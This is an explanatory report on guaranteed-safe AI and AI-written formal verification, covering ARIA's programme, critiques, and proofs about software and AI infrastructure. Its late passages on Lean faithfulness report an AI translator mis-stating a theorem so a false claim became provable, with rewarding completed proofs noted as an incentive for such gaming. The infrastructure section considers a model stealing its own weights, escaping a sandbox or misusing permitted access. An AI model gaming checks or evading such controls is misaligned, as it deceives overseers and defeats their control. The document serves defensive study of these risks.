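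| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
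| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But its definition also admits a guarantee that holds only as computation grows without limit. Stopping such a computation after a day gives an estimate, which may still miss a rare kind of failure.

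The proposal's eight example applications range from translating C code into Rust to stabilising the climate. The specification for the code translation is fairly clear. The two programs must do the same thing, and the new one must not contain certain security flaws. For a medical assistant, the world model is a model of the human body and the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases", which describes a goal but is not something a verifier could check.

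### The stronger version: provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further in *Provably safe systems*. They expected that powerful deployed AI systems would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead be used to discover useful algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof attached. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Tamper-resistant hardware would run code only after checking its proof.

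Checking proofs is the easy part of the proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a Metamath proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python, which works no matter how clever the proof's author is. They propose using such checks widely. To stop a terrorist from making a virus, for example, AI chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

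They call this the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful AI may find that way.

The argument works for an exact description of a computer, but it shows only that a proof exists. The shortest proof may be far too long to write down, as it can be for a network with a few hundred ReLUs, so a system can be safe even if nobody ever finds the proof. A proof also does not rule out attacks that exploit something the description omits. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about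 the hardware too, but they list a practical framework for such proofs as an unsolved problem.

### A plan for the power grid

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a research programme on these ideas, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. One intended application is balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple explains in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that grid operators do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready. The UK spends over £3 billion a year on grid balancing.

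A simplified example with invented numbers shows what each component does. Suppose an AI plans which power stations to keep ready for the next half-hour.

**World model.** Demand will be between 29 and 31 gigawatts, and wind farms will supply between 5 and 8. At most one gigawatt of other capacity will fail.

**Specification.** Supply must cover demand. If C is the capacity of the other stations in the plan, this means

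C + wind − failures ≥ demand

for every combination the model allows.

**Verifier.** The worst combination is 5 gigawatts of wind, 1 of failures and 31 of demand. If the AI proposes C = 26, supply could fall to 30, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. With C = 27, supply is at least 27 + 5 − 1 = 31, so the plan passes. This sum is the certificate, and anyone can check it without knowing how the AI arrived at the plan.

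A real certificate would have to cover power lines, voltages and second-to-second changes. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that a direct proof that a neural controller keeps a grid stable may be out of reach, and suggests learned certificates instead, such as neural Lyapunov functions. For systems that act on their own, Ammann describes runtime assurance, with guarantees that cover the main controller, monitor and backup together.

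Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For half-hour steps, this gives:

| Chance that the model is wrong in a given half-hour | Guaranteed safety over a day | Guaranteed safety over a year |
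|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 98.3% |

As with the neural controllers, ε has to come from measurements, here records of weather, demand and breakdowns.

Engineers can make the model safer by widening its ranges, but this can raise operating costs. If the model allows the wind to drop to zero, it can never overestimate the wind, but C must then be 32. The operator would have to keep five more gigawatts on standby, and the AI is supposed to reduce that kind of expense.

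### What ARIA has funded

ARIA gives the budget of its Safeguarded AI programme as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The original design had three parts: mathematical tools for writing models and checking certificates, machine learning to build an AI that could use those tools, and applications. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would help build international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

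ARIA funded 22 theory projects and asked them to produce a common, dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part.

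It cancelled that grant in autumn 2025, close to the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team seemed less valuable, because commercial models would probably soon have many of the required abilities. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

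In 2026 ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. It had assumed that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, but said that progress had disproved this assumption. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. The new thesis, from May 2026, acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead.

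The programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks the results. Including attackers is sensible because they can exploit whatever the proofs leave out.

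Most of the results ARIA had published by late 2026 are preparatory. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses, and is now working with industrial partners. Two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system. ARIA has not announced a gatekeeper that controls an AI in operation. It still lists the grid as a possible application, but the work has moved towards software, where engineers already know how to write specifications and don't need to model weather or people.

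### Dickson's objections and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of the proposal. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann and others, 2025) replies to Dickson and other critics. It argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but does not claim that success is certain.

**Models are approximate.** Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the dangers are in the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not the physics of the landing or a short circuit in the computer.

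Ammann replies that a model does not have to be exact if it is conservative. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup controller when they differ.

This answers the objection for engineered systems with known limits and a safe fallback, such as the grid or an aircraft, but it is less convincing elsewhere. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose developers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on the model's error.

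People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the AI to be safe under all of those behaviours. The 2016 agenda had already described a difficulty with this approach for self-driving cars, which have no safe plan if other drivers may do anything. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how to build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Neither of the two proposals contains such a model.

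**Data are incomplete.** Even perfect equations need data on a system's initial state. Dickson notes that mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that only precise predictions need complete data. The grid plan supports this, since its proof requires no forecast for any particular wind turbine. But Ammann's answer holds only if a few coarse measurements are enough to bound the harm, and nobody knows which measurements those would be for a new virus in a human body.

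**Biology and society are too complex for such proofs.** Dickson gives the example of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was near the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine, but no simulation of a body. Such a machine could still make a pathogen that is missing from the list. A list of permitted sequences would prevent that, but it would also block every new medicine until somebody approved it. In the same paper, they also propose an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection to that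 proposal stands. He raises a similar problem for misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context.

Dickson argues that guarantees of zero failures are unrealistic, and thinks that most advocates are promising them. Martínez Suñé, now the ARIA programme's science and technology lead, replied that the approach does not depend on such guarantees, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This is true of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, because they write of machines that provably cannot do harm.

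**Guarantees will cover only short periods.** Ammann accepts that this may be true but argues that short guarantees can be enough. As in runtime assurance, the verifier only has to check, every step or two, that the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. This works only if the backup can undo or contain what the AI has done, so it does not help with a molecule that causes cancer ten years later or a published text that nobody can withdraw.

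**AI may help too late.** Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but doubts it will transform the modelling of physics and biology before it becomes dangerously capable. Ammann thinks current AI can speed up both proofs and modelling. Progress since then supports the optimism about proofs, and led ARIA to stop funding specialised machine learning. There is much less evidence that AI can write world models that people can trust to be conservative.

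**A proof may describe a different machine from the one in use.** The owner of a synthesis machine cannot easily tell whether its chips match those in the proof, and a chatbot's user cannot tell which model is answering. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann describes this as an open problem and says that solving it will take further work on secure hardware and cryptography.

The replies make a good case for using the method on well-understood machines and on software, but they do not answer Dickson's objections where the danger depends on how people, societies or living bodies respond.

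### What a Gödel-style proof can rule out

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, some true statements cannot be proved from it. NIST (2026) presents the proof as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

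A textbook argument in the same tradition shows that no fixed, automatic safeguard can correctly label every possible program "safe" or "harmful". If such a filter existed, someone could write a program that runs the filter on its own code, does harm if the label is "safe", and does nothing if the label is "harmful". Either label would be wrong.

This argument does not refute Guaranteed Safe AI, because a verifier may return "unknown". A gatekeeper that blocks everything without a proof would block the troublesome program, along with some safe ones. Incompleteness therefore reduces usefulness without letting harm go undetected. One can still prove a particular plan safe, as in the grid example. The argument also does not show how often practical safeguards fail or how much effort an attacker needs.

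The advice to keep monitoring is compatible with the proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching a system in operation for signs that its world model is wrong.

### How safety experts rank this kind of work

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Participants scored each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues then ranked the areas by the product of the two average scores.

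Practical evaluation and monitoring scored higher than theoretical work. Forecasting how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with 21.25 points out of 25. Next came tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, followed by tests for deception, monitoring of AI agents, and tests of hacking ability. Six of the top ten areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

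The ranking is weak evidence against work on proofs. Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part, and most rated just a few areas, so the average importance of the top-ranked area comes from three people. The question about money also favoured cheap, quick research. Understanding a model's internal reasoning, for instance, scored high on importance but low on the progress expected from 10 million dollars. ARIA's programme has a budget several times that size and runs for three and a half years. The survey closed in March 2025, before the advances in AI that led ARIA to change its plans.

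## Proofs of ordinary software written by AI

Formal proofs about ordinary software are decades older than proofs about neural networks, but they used to take so much expert work that few programs had them. In 2026 AI systems began to do most of that work. These proofs are about conventional code, such as file readers and encryption programs, rather than the weights of a model.

### Why code is easier to verify than weights

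Each part of a program has a purpose. For example, a routine might copy n bytes into a block of memory. One can prove once that it writes to the first n positions of the block and nowhere else. This reusable result is called a lemma. For any other part of the program that calls the routine, a proof can rely on the lemma and only has to show that the caller's block has room for n bytes.

A proof about a loop can likewise stay the same length however many times the loop runs. Suppose a loop copies one byte per pass, adds 1 to a counter i, and runs only while i is less than n. If i is at most n before a pass, it is still at most n afterwards. Since i starts at 0, it never exceeds n, whether the loop runs ten times or ten million times.

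Neural networks have little of the structure that helps in proofs about ordinary programs. Verifiers split into cases on individual ReLUs because no one can state the purpose of any single ReLU, and a fact proved about one network rarely helps verify another. Retraining changes nearly every weight and invalidates the old proof, whereas a programmer who edits one function can usually keep the lemmas about the others. Programs also tend to come with a description of what they should do, such as a manual, a set of tests or a public standard.

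In the worst case, code is harder to verify than a ReLU network. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will crash, while a complete verifier for ReLU networks always finishes eventually. But programmers rarely write worst-case programs. They usually have a reason to think their code will work, and a proof can often follow the same reasoning.

### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

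The human effort of verifying software is usually measured against seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that manages memory and keeps programs apart). Its developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what the specification requires for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code. At the same effort per line of code, verifying a library of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years.

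Much of this labour goes into finding steps that a proof assistant will accept. A proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof and rejects wrong ones, no matter who wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because a model that makes up a step only has to try again. Most neural network verifiers, by contrast, return verdicts that no second program checks.

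category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an idea of how quickly this changed. Its developers proved that every transaction their blockchain accepts can pay at least its own processing fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when they wrote it by hand because AI agents were still poor at Rocq. They now say they would not be surprised if agents could do more than 95 per cent of it.

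### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a far bigger project, in which Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem had the model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had earlier looked for compact proofs about small transformers. Their motive this time was that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so defenders need a way to show that code has none.

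All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. To fuzz a library, developers write a small test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. This test program already contains most of a specification, because it defines the input and the code that should handle it without failing.

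The theorem keeps the test but replaces the inputs that the fuzzer happened to try with all inputs up to a certain size:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program, running on the modelled machine, exits normally.*

A normal exit here means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program may use, and an assertion is a check that programmers write into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

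For example, suppose a library reads the length n of a label from the first byte of its input, then copies the next n bytes into a block with room for 16. The prover must justify every compiled instruction that accesses memory. For the copy, this requires showing that n is at most 16. But the program guarantees only that n is a single byte, which can be as large as 255, so the prover cannot complete the proof.

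The prover is stuck here because the library has a bug. An input of n = 17 followed by 17 more bytes overflows the block. Once a programmer adds a line that rejects labels longer than 16 bytes, the prover can use that limit to finish the proof. In other cases, a prover can get stuck because it has missed that the limit follows from another part of the code.

A fuzzer would find this bug in seconds. If the library first compared four bytes of the input with a checksum and stopped when they differed, however, a random input would reach the copy only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Fuzzers can get past some checks like this. A prover does not need to, because it has to show that the copy is safe for every input that could reach it, which does not require producing such an input.

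OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the real project, in which software automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and Claude then tried to prove them. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, and prepared fixes for them. One bug in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, was a buffer overflow, the same type of error as in the made-up library.

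Claude finished proofs for 239 test programs, totaling 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that pace 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than full correctness and proofs about machine code are longer. Even so, no group of human experts could have attempted a project of this size.

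### What the no-crash proofs leave out

Each proof is about one compiled file for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. It assumes that the program runs as a single thread and that Linux and the processor behave as the model describes. It covers only the code that the fuzz test can reach, so it does not verify functions that no test calls or applications that use the library in ways the test does not.

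Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most use x86 or ARM processors and a different version of the standard C library, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, citing the RISC-V researchers' own caveat. The bug fixes help on every processor because most of the mistakes were in the shared source code. The proofs do not carry over in the same way, because a compiler produces different instructions for each processor and may introduce an error in only one version.

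Leip's team at the security company Zellic is working with V12 on x86, where the library code shows why others started with RISC-V. Before an ordinary C program on x86 reaches its own code, the usual standard library, glibc, runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library in the RISC-V project. One routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simpler library and 316, including 45 jumps, in the version glibc uses on the team's processor.

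The team began in mid-September 2026 with frontier models and human experts, and by the end of October had published a Lean proof about a complete run of such a program. The theorem is that every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way, though the program may crash earlier, while glibc is starting up. The proof assumes the exact processor of the team's test machine, and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. An engineer can check assumptions like these on a given computer, but they make the result much narrower than "this program works on x86".

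The no-crash property is also limited, since a compression library that turned every file into an empty one would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A no-crash theorem covers those same failures, so it does not rule out most logic bugs.

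Proving that software has no logic bugs requires a specification of correct behavior, which exists for some software. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. *Who watches the watchers* recounts a separate project in which ten AI agents wrote a new zlib implementation in Lean and proved it correct. Compression is unusually well suited to such proofs because "decompressing a compressed file returns the original" is a complete one-line specification.

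### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs about secrecy, a property that a no-crash test doesn't check. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents called AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026) that the work took four weeks and ran to more than six million lines, about twice DeepMind's figure.

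Cryptographers have long proved properties of protocols, the rules for exchanging keys and messages. But code can break a sound protocol, for example by reusing a single-use key. DeepMind's proofs extend down to machine instructions, so they address the program as well as the protocol. The team chose the security properties and has published the proofs, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026).

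| Project | Code | Property proved | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | The code does exactly what its specification requires | 200,000 lines |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 239 test programs for 123 libraries, as RISC-V instructions | No crash on any input under 64 MB | About 180 million lines |
| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | Signal's core cryptography, down to machine instructions | Security properties that the team specified | Over 3 million lines |

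The number of lines is a poor measure of achievement, since the shortest proof in the table establishes a much stronger property than the longest. Someone had to decide what an operating system kernel should do in every situation, and later what "secure" should mean for Signal, whereas the 239 weak specifications came from existing fuzz tests.

A cryptographic proof also normally assumes that attackers cannot solve certain mathematical problems quickly, which nobody has proved. And it doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the recipient's phone and reads the message on the screen.

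### Whether the theorem is the right one

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described asking Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of the company's own programs into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real but object to the further conclusion that such a program is now correct. A proof assistant can establish that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match the program or that the theorem states the intended property. Now that proofs take less effort to produce, the difficulty lies in checking those two things.

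A formal model written by AI can differ greatly from the program it is meant to describe. In one experiment that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the general description of Raft from the original paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier AI systems, such formal models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the actual code.

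Even when the model is right, the theorem may not state what was intended. Cornish and colleagues (2026) gave an AI translator the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The translator wrote the statement in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Rewarding an AI agent for completing proofs gives it an incentive to make this kind of change. In another study, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of the graduate-level statements an agent produced, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original.

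Runtime Verification sells verification services, so it benefits if people think experts are still necessary. But the figures come from other researchers, and Keles (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles, who is optimistic about the technology, argues that a person can easily check a bug report because it claims only that one bad input exists, whereas a proof covers all inputs and a mistake in any definition can invalidate the proof. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved.

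Keles also thinks AI has weakened the old safeguards. When a proof took years, other experts had time to review the specification and build further systems on it, and they still found bugs in verified systems. Keles guesses that the amount of "formally verified" software may have grown a thousandfold, far more than the same community can review.

The binary-level projects avoid part of this problem because they prove facts about the instructions that the processor runs. Their proofs don't rely on the compiler or on a description of the source code, written by hand or by AI, that could be wrong. One model of the processor works for programs in many languages, and the work of checking it benefits every later proof. Keles agrees that this helps but considers the models that must still be trusted, those of the processor and of Linux, to be large.

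Using fuzz tests as specifications gave Claude no opportunity to weaken the requirement, because people wrote the tests before anyone planned to prove anything, and a program translated them. This works because the requirement is so modest. No fuzz test states a property such as "the database never loses a confirmed payment". *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay by Mike Dodds of Galois, describes how often nobody has written down such properties anywhere else.

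When the proof must be about a model of the code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend generating the model with a conventional program that follows fixed rules. If a rule is wrong, engineers can correct it once for all translations, which they cannot do for an AI's individual mistakes. An easier check is to run the model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. This does not prove that the two are equivalent, but it would probably have shown quickly that the Etcd model differed from the real program.

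Proof assistants can have bugs, and a language model that makes millions of attempts is more likely than a human mathematician to stumble on one that makes the assistant accept a false theorem. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that an additional tool, comparator, is becoming the standard way to validate them.

Verified code is still useful. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers on millions of random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose optimising core has a machine-checked proof in Rocq. The researchers could see from the proof's scope where to look for bugs, and they found errors in parts of CompCert that it did not cover at the time. In the optimising core, they found none of the errors that they had found in every other compiler.

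### The software around an AI model

A company that runs a language model depends on a lot of ordinary software. An inference server runs the model on incoming requests, and storage systems hold the weights. A sandbox confines the programs that an AI agent writes, access controls limit what the agent may read or change, and compilers turn all of this software into machine code. The new proof methods apply to this software because none of it is a neural network.

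In June 2026, RAND, a US research institute, examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure machine learning infrastructure. *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), on the discussion site Society Speaks, put the same question to the public. Some components already have proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the seL4 kernel, which can keep programs on the same processor apart, and CompCert, a realistic compiler with a proof. Tolmach and Klaus mention verified cryptography running in the Linux kernel. Amazon has used Lean to prove properties of its access-control policy language, Cedar, for example that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one that permits it. It then compares the Lean version with the production code on random inputs.

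However, AI companies mostly use other software. Agents' sandboxes usually run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, several thousand times as many as seL4. CompCert compiles C for ordinary processors, but models run on graphics processors, which have their own compilers.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now funds Keystone, a cybersecurity project that aims to build an inference server with machine-checked guarantees against requests that bring the service down and against leaks between customers whose queries share a graphics processor. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the plan, which involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. ARIA expects AI to write most of the proofs, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That principle holds if people choose the theorem and the checker is sound.

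*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes several further projects, including proofs that when an AI rewrites a piece of software, the new version keeps the behaviour and security properties of the old. It also proposes a programming environment in which several AI agents share machines but cannot cross each other's boundaries. Today an organisation can give each agent its own machine or container, but this is inefficient. Sharing machines safely would require proofs about the compiler or the language's runtime system, because an error there could allow access that the source code forbids.

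A third proposal is to limit how much data a machine, process or agent can send out. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and verified network equipment limits the data leaving the building to 4 gigabytes a day. Stealing the weights over the network would then take at least 250 days, even if an attacker or the model itself controlled every computer behind the limit. The proof would need to cover only the equipment that counts the bytes, which can be small and simple.

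The limit has to be high enough for the service's ordinary answers, though, and a thief could hide stolen data among them. It also does little to protect small secrets, because a 20-byte password fits within any limit that leaves the service usable.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes furthest in designing the software's surroundings to suit the proofs. It proposes data centres with minimal, purpose-built features and formal methods for the most critical components. The software would be fixed, there would be few connections, and very few people could enter. RAND considers such a centre feasible with proven technology, but recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions would rule out many ordinary uses.

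| Component | Proofs so far | What a full proof could exclude | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Keystone has begun work | One customer's data leaking to another through a software error | A harmful answer to the customer who asked |
| Sandbox | seL4, but not the Linux systems in common use | An agent's program escaping through a flaw in the kernel | Damage through connections that the sandbox allows |
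| Access control | Properties of Cedar's rules | The system granting a request that its policy forbids | A bad policy, stolen passwords, misuse of permitted access |
| Compiler | CompCert, for C | Machine code that differs from the source program | Mistakes in the source program |
| Weight storage | Some encryption code | An error in the encryption software that exposes stored weights | Theft by someone who holds the key |

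Faulty or tampered hardware also remains in every row.

Misuse of permitted access is the hardest of these threats to address with a proof. Suppose an agent may read a company's customer list and send email. If it emails the list to a stranger, the sandbox, the access controls and the server have all worked as specified. The company could add a rule that the agent may only email existing customers, and prove that the software enforces it. The agent could still send one customer another customer's address, or persuade a customer to make a bad payment. Each further rule needs a formal statement of what the agent must not do, and nobody knows how to write one for the content of an email.
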